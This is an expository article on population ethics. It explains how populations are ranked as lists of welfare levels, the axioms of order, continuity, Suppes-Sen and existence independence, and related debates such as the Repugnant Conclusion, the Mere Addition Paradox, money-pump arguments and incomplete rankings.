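# The Suppes-Sen principle, existence independence of the best off and worst off, and other basic axioms for ranking populations

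## Populations as lists of welfare levels, and the five axioms

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with choices affecting how many people will live and who they will be. Its central question is when one population is better than another, if the two may differ both in size and in how well their members' lives go. Greaves gives some everyday examples in *Population axiology*. Should a couple have another child? How should a health service divide life-saving resources between the young, who may go on to have children, and the old? How much should people do to stop climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can support?

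Much of the formal work on ranking populations starts from axioms, conditions that an acceptable ranking should meet. This section covers five: order, continuity, the Suppes-Sen principle, existence independence of the best off and existence independence of the worst off. All five are stated for populations written as lists of welfare levels.

### Lives as numbers, populations as lists

The axioms rank populations by lifetime welfare, a number for how well a person's whole life goes for that person. Economists often call this "utility" or "well-being". *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) includes in it enjoyment and the absence of pain, but also health, length of life, autonomy, liberty, understanding, accomplishment and good relationships. The account has to be this broad because nothing else about a population enters the ranking, so if liberty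 is good for people, their welfare numbers must already reflect that. Someone who thinks that desert or a shared culture matters in its own right need not object at this stage because, as Greaves points out, one can hold such values fixed and compare populations that differ only in welfare.

By convention, zero is the neutral level, so a life above zero is worth living and a life below it is not. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) describes a neutral life as one that is, for the person leading it, as good as a life without any experiences. Whether adding a person at zero leaves the world exactly as good as before is a separate question. The critical level is the welfare at which adding one person makes a population neither better nor worse, and theories differ on whether it is zero, some positive number, or a number that depends on who else exists.

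A population contains everyone who ever lives, past, present and future. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that if we instead ranked populations by average welfare within a single period, painlessly killing a person below the average would count as an improvement, provided it affected nobody else. When the unit is a whole life, killing shortens a life but does not change the number of people who ever live.

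A population is a finite list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of welfare levels, one for each person. The list (10) is one person at welfare 10, and (6, 6) is two people at 6. If Ann has 6 and Bob has 3, and in another possible history Ann has 3 and Bob has 6, the two populations are equally good, and they would still be equally good if two strangers took Ann's and Bob's places. This property is called anonymity, and it lets us sort every list from worst off to best off without changing how good the population is. For example, x = (7, 2, 5) becomes (2, 5, 7), and x[1] = 2, x[2] = 5 and x[3] = 7 are the welfare levels at ranks 1, 2 and 3. A person's rank can change when someone is added. If we add someone at 3, the person at 5 moves from rank 2 to rank 3. We write (x, z) for the population x with one more person at welfare z, and (z)ₙ for a population of n people who all have welfare z.

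A social welfare relation, written ≽, ranks populations, where x ≽ y means that population x is at least as good as population y. Population x is better than y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and the two are equally good if both hold. If neither holds, they are unranked.

### Eight theories to test the axioms on

The quickest way to get such a relation is to write a formula that gives each population a value, then rank populations by that value. The table lists eight well-known theories, the last of which compares populations by a rule that isn't based on a single value for each one.

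| Theory | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Add up everyone's welfare | x₁ + … + xₙ |
| Prioritarianism | Transform each person's welfare so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person is, then add | g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) |
| Average utilitarianism | Divide the total by the number of people | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Subtract a fixed level c from each person's welfare, then add | (x₁ − c) + … + (xₙ − c) |
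| Number-dampened utilitarianism | Multiply the average by a function of population size that levels off | f(n) × (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Add transformed welfare with weights that shrink by a constant factor β, between 0 and 1, at each higher rank | β·g(x[1]) + β²·g(x[2]) + … + βⁿ·g(x[n]) |
| Maximin | Look only at the worst-off person | x[1] |
| Leximin | Look at the worst off, then in case of a tie at the second worst off, and so on | x is better than y if x[r] > y[r] at the first rank r where they differ |

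The function g is continuous and increasing, with g(0) = 0. Under prioritarianism it is also strictly concave, so each extra unit of welfare increases g by less than the one before. Any critical level can be combined with any such transformation. The full version of rank-discounted utilitarianism in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) uses both, summing βʳ(g(x[r]) − g(c)) over the ranks. The table shows the case c = 0.

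Number-dampened utilitarianism is a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. Ng (1989) proposed it as Theory X′ in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* It ranks populations by their average welfare multiplied by f(n), where n is the number of people. If f(n) = n, it is total utilitarianism, and if f is constant, it is average utilitarianism. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in between, where f is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for any larger number. This ranks populations of one or two people by their totals, and populations of four or more by their averages.

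Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, divide these views in a way that matters a good deal for the independence axioms. Under total, prioritarian and critical-level views, the value of a world is a sum to which each person contributes separately, whereas under average, number-dampened and rank-discounted views, a person's contribution depends on the other people in that world.

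The populations (10) and (6, 6) show how total, average and rank-discounted utilitarianism differ. Under total utilitarianism, the two people at 6 are better, since the totals are 10 and 12. Under average utilitarianism, the one person at 10 is better, since the averages are 10 and 6. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism, the ranking depends on β. With untransformed welfare, the values are 10β for the single person and 6β + 6β² for the pair, so the pair is better exactly when β is above two thirds. At β = 0.9 the values are 9 and 10.26, and at β = 0.5 they are 5 and 4.5.

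The same pair shows that the ranking by totals depends on where zero is set. If we subtract 5 from every welfare level, the populations become (5) and (1, 1). The ranking by averages is unchanged, but the ranking by totals reverses, since 5 is more than 2. Total utilitarianism therefore makes sense only if the neutral level is in the right place. Critical-level utilitarianism with c = 5 makes this same subtraction before adding up welfare levels. Maximin requires only that we can tell which of two people is worse off.

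Leximin, as the table defines it, compares only populations of equal size. At least two versions extend it to unequal sizes, and they can disagree. Asheim and Zuber compare the populations rank by rank up to the size of the smaller one, and compare the extra people's welfare with a critical level only if all those ranks tie. On that version (10) is better than (6, 6), because 10 exceeds 6 at rank 1. An earlier version, which Blackorby and his co-authors proposed in 1996, first adds notional people at the critical level to the smaller population until the sizes match. If that level is zero, (10) becomes (0, 10), so (6, 6) is better.

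Most of this disagreement disappears when the populations being compared are the same size. Total, average, critical-level and number-dampened utilitarianism all rank such populations by the sum of welfare. Greaves stresses that a person can be quite sure that summing is right for a fixed number of people and still have no view about what to do when the number varies.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

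The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit showed in writings between 1976 and 1984 that it follows from total utilitarianism.

A ranking has this implication if, for all welfare levels y > z > 0 and every size k, there is a larger size n such that (z)ₙ is better than (y)ₖ. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019) quotes Parfit's wording, which concerns populations of at least ten billion, but the same arithmetic applies to much smaller populations. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2025) compares ten people at welfare level 10 with 101 people at level 1, which represents barely surviving in poverty. Total welfare is 100 in the first population and 101 in the second.

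Several of the other theories avoid this conclusion. Average utilitarianism gives the ten people a value of 10 and the larger population a value of 1. Under rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.9 and untransformed welfare, the ten people have a value of about 58.6, while a population at welfare 1 stays below 9 however large it is, because the weights shrink fast enough to keep their sum bounded. Number-dampened utilitarianism also limits the value of a population at welfare 1 if f is bounded above. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level above 1 gives each additional life at welfare 1 a negative value.

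But this escape brings another problem. If ten people are at 10, adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, whereas adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks adding the one life not worth living as better. Sakamoto uses this case to illustrate what Gustaf Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive c has a similar defect, since it ranks a population with enough good lives just below c as worse than one in which everybody's life is terrible.

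Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, start from formal proofs that no formula can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other principle. Some people have responded by accepting the conclusion. Ng did so in 1989 for impartial comparisons, and Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Additively-separable and rank-discounted variable-population social welfare functions*, report a joint statement by 29 economists and philosophers that an adequate theory need not avoid it.

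### From formulas to axioms

Blackorby and colleagues date the axiomatic method in population ethics to Parfit's objection. Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion had become a requirement that one could use to test any theory, including theories nobody had yet thought of.

An axiom here is a condition that the relation ≽ either satisfies or fails to satisfy. A formula settles every comparison at once, so anyone who accepts it must accept all its consequences, whereas an axiom settles far less. Some axioms rank particular pairs. The Suppes-Sen principle, for example, implies that (3, 8) is better than (2, 8). Others only link one comparison to another, such as "if x is at least as good as y, then x with an extra person is at least as good as y with the same extra person". One can then ask whether any ranking satisfies a given set of axioms and, if none does, which of them are compatible. *Utilitarianism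 on the front lines* (Vanadia and Shaw 2022) describes this as a way to find out what one must give up to accept each axiom. Sometimes only one family of formulas satisfies a set of axioms, so one can assess the formulas by assessing the axioms.

The five axioms, in plain words, are these.

1. Order: every population is at least as good as itself, of any two populations at least one is at least as good as the other, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
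2. Continuity: a ranking does not flip at the limit of a series of ever smaller welfare changes.
3. The Suppes-Sen principle: of two equally large populations, the one that is at least as high at every rank and higher at some rank is better.
4. Existence independence of the best off: adding to two equally large populations the same person, at least as well off as everyone in both, does not change their ranking.
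5. Existence independence of the worst off: adding to two populations of any sizes the same person, at most as well off as anyone in either, does not change their ranking.

Continuity, the Suppes-Sen principle and existence independence of the best off apply only to comparisons between populations of the same size, so they don't directly constrain how (10) ranks against (6, 6). Order and existence independence of the worst off also apply to populations of different sizes. Order guarantees that (10) and (6, 6) can be ranked. Existence independence of the worst off guarantees that their ranking stays the same if a person at welfare level 3 is added to both, giving (3, 10) and (3, 6, 6). The five axioms together don't determine whether (10) or (6, 6) is better, because total utilitarianism and rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.5 both satisfy all five but rank the two populations in opposite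 ways.

The five axioms come from Asheim and Zuber, two economists who wanted a criterion for judging climate policies that change how many people will ever live. They add two more. The first is that a critical level exists, at zero or above, at least for additions to populations in which nobody is above that level. The second, existence of egalitarian equivalence, is that whenever x is better than y, there is some welfare level z such that perfectly equal populations at z fall strictly between x and y at arbitrarily large sizes. Together, the seven axioms single out the full version of rank-discounted utilitarianism, which includes a critical level. Asheim and Zuber call existence of egalitarian equivalence the key to avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

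Later authors differ on which of the axioms they call "uncontroversial". Spears and Stefánsson apply the word to order, continuity and the Suppes-Sen principle. Vanadia and Shaw apply it to all five axioms and to the existence of a critical level. However, they reverse the inequality in the worst-off axiom, so that the added person is at least as well off as the worst off. This is evidently a mistake in copying from Asheim and Zuber.

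## Order: can all populations be ranked, and ranked consistently?

The order axiom combines three conditions. Reflexivity requires every population to be at least as good as itself, which hardly anyone disputes. Transitivity requires that x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Completeness requires every pair of populations to be ranked. It concerns the ranking, not our knowledge of it, so someone with no idea how (10) compares with (6, 6) can still accept that either one is better or they are equally good.

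Philosophers have proposed giving up transitivity, and others have proposed giving up completeness, in both cases partly to escape Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox.

### Two arguments for transitivity

Some arguments support only conditions weaker than transitivity. Quasi-transitivity requires only that "better than" be transitive. It allows x and y to be equally good, and y and z to be equally good, while x is better than z. Acyclicity is weaker still and rules out only cycles, such as x being better than y, y better than z, and z better than x.

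John Broome argues that "better than" is transitive because of what comparatives mean. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat, and Broome holds that every comparative works this way as a matter of logic. A sceptic can reply by asking instead which of two populations an impartial observer has more reason to hope for, or which one somebody ought to choose if those two were the only options. Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* quotes Gustaf Arrhenius's remark that "ought to be chosen from this pair" has no plausible analogue of transitivity. If one of these relations can serve the purpose in ethics that we wanted "better than" to serve, we learn from Broome's argument how to use the word "better" but little about how to choose between populations.

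The money-pump argument is about choice, so the sceptic can't escape it by changing the word. Suppose a planner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and starts with X. In the textbook version, an exploiter offers her Z for X, then Y for Z, then X⁻ for Y, where X⁻ is X minus a small payment. She likes every trade, but ends up having paid for what she had at the start. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, concedes that foresight defeats this version. A planner who foresees the third trade knows that the second leads to X⁻, so she stops at Z.

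Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works against planners who look ahead. The exploiter first offers the planner X⁻ for X. If she refuses, he offers Y for X, and if she refuses again, he offers Z for X. Trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer. She would accept Z at the last offer, so at the second offer she is really choosing between Y and Z, and she would take Y. At the first offer she is therefore really choosing between X⁻ and Y, so she takes X⁻, although she could have kept X by refusing every offer.

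To get from this story to a claim about betterness, the argument needs five premises.

1. Anyone who prefers X to Y would still prefer X after some small loss.
2. A rational planner predicts her own later choices, and at each point considers only what she can still reach.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. If certain preferences would force a person into irrational conduct in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation.
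5. It isn't irrational to prefer better populations to worse ones.

The first four premises imply that cyclic preferences are irrational, and the fifth then implies that betterness has no cycles. The second premise is the most criticized. A resolute planner could decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and stick to that. But then at the last offer she keeps X when she could have had Z, which she prefers, so she avoids exploitation only by not acting on her cyclic ranking.

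Even if all five premises hold, they establish only acyclicity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity. An earlier attempt by Gustafsson to cover those other failures replaces the options with lotteries and needs a further premise, a dominance principle for choices under risk. This gap matters in population ethics because the best-known case against transitivity need not involve a cycle.

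### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's paradox compares three populations. In this version, which follows a shortcut due to Ng, they are as follows.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 10, and 990 more at 1 | 1,090 | 1.09 |
| B | The same 1,000 people as in A+, all at 1.1 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

Three judgements about these populations seem plausible. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds 990 people whose lives are worth living. B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, higher total welfare and perfect equality. And A is better than B, because ten excellent lives are better than a thousand lives barely worth living.

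The judgements are inconsistent if "better than" is transitive. Since A is better than B and B is better than A+, A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement. This contradiction does not depend on completeness. Anyone who keeps the first two judgements and transitivity must give up the claim that A is better than B. If A+ is at least as good as A, and not merely "not worse", then B is better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

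Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels give up transitivity instead. Temkin argues that the considerations relevant to comparing two outcomes can depend on which two are being compared. The inequality in A+ does not count against it in a comparison with A, because the 990 poorer people would otherwise not exist, but it does in a comparison with B, because the same people could have been better off. If so, A+ has no single degree of goodness that stays the same across comparisons, and we have no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive. Rachels argues from sequences of experiences. A year of agony seems better than a hundred years of slightly milder pain, which seems better than a far longer period of even milder pain. After enough steps we reach a very long period of slight discomfort, which seems better than the year of agony.

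Arguments like Rachels's resemble the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough of them clearly does. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that several impossibility theorems in population ethics have little more force than such puzzles. If "better than" is vague, some step in the sequence can fail even though no particular step definitely fails. This reply suits long sequences of small steps, but it helps less with the three populations above, where each of the three judgements seems clear by itself.

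Temkin's explanation is more persuasive there, but how damaging its consequences are depends on how one compares A+ with A. If someone thinks that the extra lives make A+ better than A, their ranking has a full cycle and the money pump applies, so they would start with A and pay to end up with A again. Someone who thinks only that A+ is not worse than A has a ranking that violates quasi-transitivity but not acyclicity, and the five premises give them no reason to change their mind.

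### How little consistency the paradox needs

To see whether the trouble comes from asking for a ranking at all, Stewart starts instead from a rule that picks out the permissible options from any menu. His only condition on the rule is Path Independence. If we split a menu into two smaller ones, pick the permissible options from each and then choose among those, we must end up with the same permissible options as if we had chosen from the whole menu at once. Path Independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together. A permissible option stays permissible when other options disappear, and an impermissible option doesn't become permissible merely because other impermissible options disappear.

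Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a mild disability, or the same child without the disability. Having no child may be permissible whatever the alternatives. Having the child with the disability may be permissible if the only alternative is having no child, but impermissible if the couple could have the same child without it. Path Independence is fairly permissive and allows this pattern, though no complete and transitive ranking yields it.

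The paradox still arises. Suppose that A+ is permissible when the only alternative is A, and impermissible when the only alternative is B. When all three are available, A+ can't be permissible, because it would then remain permissible when B is the only alternative. A can't be the only permissible option either. If it were, B would be impermissible, so removing B could not make A+ permissible, yet A+ is permissible when A is the only alternative. At least one of the three must be permissible, so B is, and it remains permissible when A is the only alternative. Stewart counts this as a form of the Repugnant Conclusion, although it is milder than the claim that B is better than A.

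Johann Frick rejects the step about A. He thinks A+ is unjust when B is available, because its inequality was avoidable, but not when the only alternative is A. With all three on the menu, only A is permissible, and when B is removed A+ becomes permissible too. Stewart replies that if comparisons may vary from menu to menu without limit, every possible pattern of choice fits some set of transitive rankings, one for each menu, and the theory rules out nothing. Frick therefore needs principles that connect the menus. Frick also holds that if a planner knows all three options will come up one after another, the verdict for the full menu applies from the start. Mere addition is then impermissible even while only A and A+ are on offer.

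Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, traces the paradox to something weaker than Path Independence, namely quasi-transitivity in choices between two options. Cato then shows that acyclicity alone does not produce it, by constructing a ranking called Theory α. Under this theory, x is better than y in two cases only:

- x and y are the same size, and x has the higher total.
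- x is smaller and has the higher average, and y is not simply x with people added.

Theory α has no cycles. A better population is never larger, so all the populations in a cycle would have to be the same size. Their totals would then have to fall at each step and still return to the starting value, which is impossible. Theory α also implies all three judgements. Neither A nor A+ is better than the other, because A+ is A with people added. B is better than A+ because it has a higher total at the same size. A is better than B because it is smaller and has a higher average.

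Cato acknowledges that theory α implies the Sadistic Conclusion, though a variant that compares the worst off instead of averages avoids it. Both versions have a worse problem. By definition, a larger population can never be better than a smaller one, so ten people at 10 are no better than one person at −100. Theory α proves that the three judgements are compatible with acyclicity, but hardly anyone could accept it as an account of which populations are better.

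### A ranking with gaps

Giving up completeness is less drastic, and critical-range views are the standard way to do it. On a critical-range view, x is at least as good as y only if x's critical-level utilitarian total is at least as high as y's for every critical level c in a range, here from 0 to 5. The difference between the two totals is linear in c, so checking c = 0 and c = 5 is enough.

| Population | Total at c = 0 | Total at c = 5 |
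|---|---|---|
| (10) | 10 | 5 |
| (10, 3) | 13 | 3 |
| (10, 4) | 14 | 4 |

Adding a person at 3 to (10) raises the total when c is at one end of the range and lowers it when c is at the other, so neither population is at least as good as the other. The same is true of adding a person at 4. Yet (10, 4) is better than (10, 3), since its total is higher by 1 for every c. This shows how a gap differs from a tie. If (10) and (10, 3) were equally good, any improvement to (10, 3) would make it better than (10), but (10, 4) is not better than (10).

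The view satisfies everything in the five axioms except completeness. It is transitive, because if x's total is at least as high as y's for every c, and y's is at least as high as z's for every c, then x's is at least as high as z's for every c. When populations are the same size, the subtracted amounts cancel and the view ranks them by total welfare, which satisfies continuity, the Suppes-Sen principle and existence independence of the best off. The view also satisfies existence independence of the worst off, because adding the same person at welfare w to two populations, whatever their sizes, adds w − c to both totals. Completeness therefore does not follow from the rest of the axioms.

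Gaps appeal partly because of a common intuition, summed up in Jan Narveson's slogan, that we should make people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Broome showed that "neutral" can't mean "equally good" here. If (10, 3) and (10, 4) were both exactly as good as (10), transitivity would make them exactly as good as each other, which they aren't. This contradiction doesn't arise if neutrality means a gap.

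Critical-range views also avoid the Mere Addition Paradox while keeping transitivity. With c at 0, the totals of A, A+ and B are 100, 1,090 and 1,100. With c at 5, they are 50, −3,910 and −3,900. B is better than A+, and A is unranked against both. So A+ is not worse than A, and B is not better than A. But A isn't better than B either, and most people who object to the Repugnant Conclusion think it is.

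Other defences of incompleteness don't depend on adding people. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe the usual example, a choice between life as an artist and life as a banker. Neither life seems better, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not make one better than the other, so they don't seem equally good either. Amartya Sen objects to requiring moral theories to be complete, since much of what we want from a theory of social choice doesn't need completeness. One can also hold that the true critical level is vague. Each precise way of setting it then gives a complete ranking, and two populations are unranked when those rankings disagree about them.

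The main worry about gaps in the ranking is that, as Thomas complains, it is hard to be neutral about adding people without becoming neutral about too much else. Suppose the person at 10 moves up to 11 and a second person comes into existence at 3. The existing person gains and the newcomer has a life worth living, yet (11, 3) is not better than (10) on the critical-range view, because at c = 5 the total for (11, 3) is 4 and the total for (10) is 5. Parfit's case of a generation that depletes the Earth's resources suggests the same problem on a larger scale. If the two possible futures differ in population, a view with wide gaps may not rank the far poorer one as worse.

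There is also a money pump for gaps, but it is weaker than the one for cycles. A planner who has (10, 4) may swap it for (10), and later swap (10) for (10, 3). Neither swap is for something worse, yet she ends up with a worse population than she started with. However, she doesn't have to make either swap. She can also refuse anything worse than a population she has already given up, but then her past options affect her present choices, which violates the second premise of the money-pump argument.

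### Gaps under risk

Tarsney and colleagues give a newer argument against gaps, using lotteries over populations and two principles. The first, Personal Good, is that if each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and one lottery gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, then that lottery is better. The second, Negative Dominance, is that a lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other.

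On a critical-range view with a range from 0 to 5, the two principles conflict in a case like this one, where a fair coin decides the outcome.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann at 10, Bob at 3.5, Cat at 3.5 | Ann at 10 |
| Lottery 2 | Ann at 10, Bob at 3 | Ann at 10, Cat at 3 |

Ann has welfare 10 in every outcome. Bob and Cat each have a one-half chance of existing under either lottery, and each would be better off existing under Lottery 1 than under Lottery 2. Personal Good therefore makes Lottery 1 better. But neither of Lottery 1's possible outcomes, (10, 3.5, 3.5) and (10), is at least as good as Lottery 2's outcome, (10, 3), so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 1 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues construct similar cases for the artist and the banker, and for gaps between populations of the same size.

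Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) ask in a companion paper, *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, which gaps remain possible if we accept Personal Good and leave Negative Dominance aside. They assume that the ranking of lotteries comes from a set of value functions, where one lottery is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set. They also assume some basic conditions, such as anonymity and continuity, and that there are no gaps between populations made up of the same people. These assumptions leave only critical-set views, which work like the critical-range view above but allow any set of critical levels and any continuous increasing transformation of welfare. The value functions can differ only in their critical level.

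This excludes some natural ways of being undecided. Someone torn between total and average utilitarianism might call x better than y only when both theories agree. This ranking is incomplete and transitive, but it conflicts with Personal Good once lotteries are included, because average utilitarianism does. But the result does allow a set containing every possible critical level, so that populations of different sizes are never comparable. Lederman and colleagues find this implausible. Suppose a policy doubles everyone's welfare from 1 to 2 and also raises one person's chance of existing from one half to slightly more. On this view the policy is not an improvement, although it would be if that person's chance had stayed at one half.

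Adding Negative Dominance shrinks the set to a single critical level, which makes the ranking complete. How much this counts against gaps in the ranking depends on whether Negative Dominance is more credible than the gaps are. Tarsney and colleagues, who are sympathetic to completeness, think defenders of gaps would do best to reject Negative Dominance, and the example suggests why. Lottery 1's expected total is 0.5 higher than Lottery 2's at every critical level from 0 to 5. Someone who thinks the true critical level is vague can therefore say that Lottery 1 is better on every way of making the level precise, even though no outcome of Lottery 1 is at least as good as any outcome of Lottery 2 on all of them.

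One could also reject Personal Good. Egalitarians who care about how equal people's lives turn out have a reason to, because the principle depends only on each person's prospects. They may prefer a coin flip that puts two people both at 1 or both at 0 to one that decides which of them is slightly above 1 and which is at 0. Tarsney and colleagues themselves show that Personal Good and Negative Dominance conflict even in a complete ranking when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on population size. So at least one of the two principles needs to be restricted, whether or not the ranking of populations has gaps.

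## Continuity: small changes in welfare and absolute priorities

Suppose a population starts out better than population x, and one member's welfare falls smoothly until the population is worse than x. Continuity, unlike Order, guarantees that the two were equally good at some point on the way down, provided they are the same size. Blackorby and colleagues describe Continuity as requiring trade-offs to be "gradual, without sudden jumps from better to worse".

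Formally, continuity requires that, for any population x of n people, the set of n-person populations at least as good as x is closed, and so is the set of those at most as good as x. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. So if populations y¹, y², y³, ... are all at least as good as x, and each person's welfare in them converges to that person's welfare in y, then y must be at least as good as x. An advantage can therefore vanish in the limit, but it can't become a disadvantage. For example, (5 + 1/k) is better than (5) for every positive whole number k, but the limit is (5) itself, which is only equally good.

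### Continuity across different sizes

Asheim and Zuber state the axiom in this form, which compares only populations of the same size. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, use a stronger version, which they credit to a 1984 paper by Blackorby and Donaldson. The populations in the sequence must still all be the same size, but x can be a different size.

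Total utilitarianism with ties broken in favour of the larger population illustrates the difference. On this theory, (3, 3) is better than (6), because the totals are equal and (3, 3) has more people. But (6 + 1/k) is better than (3, 3) for every k, so the ranking flips at the limit, which violates the stronger version of continuity. The theory still satisfies all five axioms, including same-size continuity, because only totals matter when sizes are equal.

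It also has no value function, meaning that we can't give each population a real number so that better populations always get higher numbers. For every total t, one person at t and two people at t/2 would need different numbers. The gaps between these pairs of numbers couldn't overlap, so each gap would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers t than fractions. *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) describes rankings of this kind and proves that the stronger continuity axiom, together with order, is enough for a value function. A companion note, *Population ethics and the existence of value functions* (2001), corrects an earlier theorem on this point. Even the stronger axiom permits a ranking on which a larger population is always better.

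### Equal-welfare equivalents

Order, the Suppes-Sen principle and same-size continuity together imply that every population has an equal-welfare equivalent. This is the welfare level e such that a population of the same size in which everyone has welfare e would be exactly as good.

We can compare (1, 9) with (z, z) for different values of z. By the Suppes-Sen principle, (z, z) is better if z is above 9 and worse if z is below 1. By continuity, the values of z at which (z, z) is at least as good form a closed set, and so do the values at which it is at most as good. Neither set is empty, and by completeness every z belongs to at least one of them. Two nonempty closed sets can't cover the whole number line without overlapping, so some z belongs to both, which means (z, z) and (1, 9) are equally good. There is only one such z, because raising z always makes (z, z) better.

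| Theory | Equal-welfare equivalent of (1, 9) |
|---|---|
| Total, average, critical-level or number-dampened utilitarianism | 5 |
| Prioritarianism, with g the square root | 4 |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism, with β = 0.5 and untransformed welfare | 3⅔ |
| Maximin | 1 |
| Leximin | None |

Leximin has no equivalent because (1, 1) is worse than (1, 9), while (z, z) is better for any z above 1, however slightly.

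When equivalents exist, they give each population size its own numerical scale, since the better of two equally large populations has the higher equivalent. They also simplify comparisons across sizes, because we can compare n people at e with m people at some other level instead of comparing two populations that each have unequal welfare levels. Asheim and Zuber use this reduction in deriving rank-discounted utilitarianism from their axioms.

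### Two rankings that jump

Leximin violates continuity because it gives absolute priority to the worse off. It ranks (1 + 1/k, 2) above (1, 100) for every k, since the worst-off person has slightly more. In the limit, the worst-off people are tied at 1, so leximin compares the second-worst off and ranks (1, 2) below (1, 100).

A ranking can also give absolute priority to reaching a threshold. Suppose we rank populations by the number of people at welfare 10 or more, with more being better, and compare totals only if those numbers are equal. Then (9, 9) is better than (10 − 1/k, 0) for every k, because nobody in either population has reached 10 and the first total is higher. But (9, 9) is worse than (10, 0), because one person reaches 10 there. This threshold rule satisfies the other four axioms, as does Asheim and Zuber's version of leximin.

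One objection to such jumps is that nobody can measure welfare exactly. If our best estimates of two populations are (1, 2) and (1, 100), leximin's ranking depends on whether the two worst-off people are exactly level, which no measurement with a margin of error can establish. Under order and continuity, a population that is better than another of the same size remains better if all the welfare levels change by less than some margin. If we compare totals, for example, (1, 100) is better than (1, 2) as long as each of the four numbers is off by less than 24.5.

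A defender of leximin can reply that this problem is about what we know, whereas the axiom is about what is better. Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the margin is large enough to be useful. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β at one millionth satisfies continuity, but it ranks (1 + d, 2) above (1, 100) once d exceeds about 0.0001. Asheim and Zuber prove that leximin is the limit of their theory as β approaches 0.

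The more serious objection is to the absolute priority that leximin gives the worst off. Asheim and Zuber consider equally well-off generations, where the present one could make a sacrifice that would benefit every later one. Under leximin the sacrifice always makes things worse, however small it is and however many generations would benefit, because the present generation would become the worst off. Someone who rejects leximin for this reason should be almost as unhappy with a very small β, so continuity captures only part of the objection.

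### Small losses and many small gains

Continuity is different from the claim that enough small goods outweigh any large one, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Papers in Population Ethics*, Thornley (2023) calls the population version of that claim Archimedeanism. Under Archimedeanism, if adding a certain kind of life makes a population better, then for any population X, some number of those lives is better than X.

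Continuity implies that a given gain outweighs some sufficiently small loss. For example, since (1, 100) is better than (1, 2), (1 − d, 100) is also better than (1, 2) for some small enough d above zero. But continuity doesn't imply that many small gains can together outweigh a given large loss. Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.4 and untransformed welfare shows this. Start with one person at 1 and any number of people at 10. Lowering the worst-off person to 0 and raising all the others to 11 makes things worse, because the weights on the higher ranks add up to less than the weight on the lowest.

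A theory can also be Archimedean and violate continuity. If we rank populations by total welfare and use leximin to break ties between populations of the same size, (3, 3) is better than (0, 6) but worse than (0, 6 + 1/k) for every k. The theory is still Archimedean because the total welfare of enough good lives exceeds any given total.

### The case for absolute priorities

People who believe that some goods have absolute priority often start with choices within one life. Thornley retells a case from Roger Crisp where a soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. The oyster feels only mild pleasure, but its life can be as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no length would make it as good as Haydn's.

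*Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* (Rendall 2012) applies this idea to populations. To compare two worlds in which everyone is equally well off, we can ask which lives we would prefer to live through, one after another. Rendall would choose a single good life over any number of mediocre ones. He gives this priority to lives that are good enough as a whole, but not to better pleasures, since a minute of a better pleasure seems worth less than ten years of a slightly lesser one. James Griffin had suggested a similar threshold, at the point where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships and accomplish something beyond staying alive.

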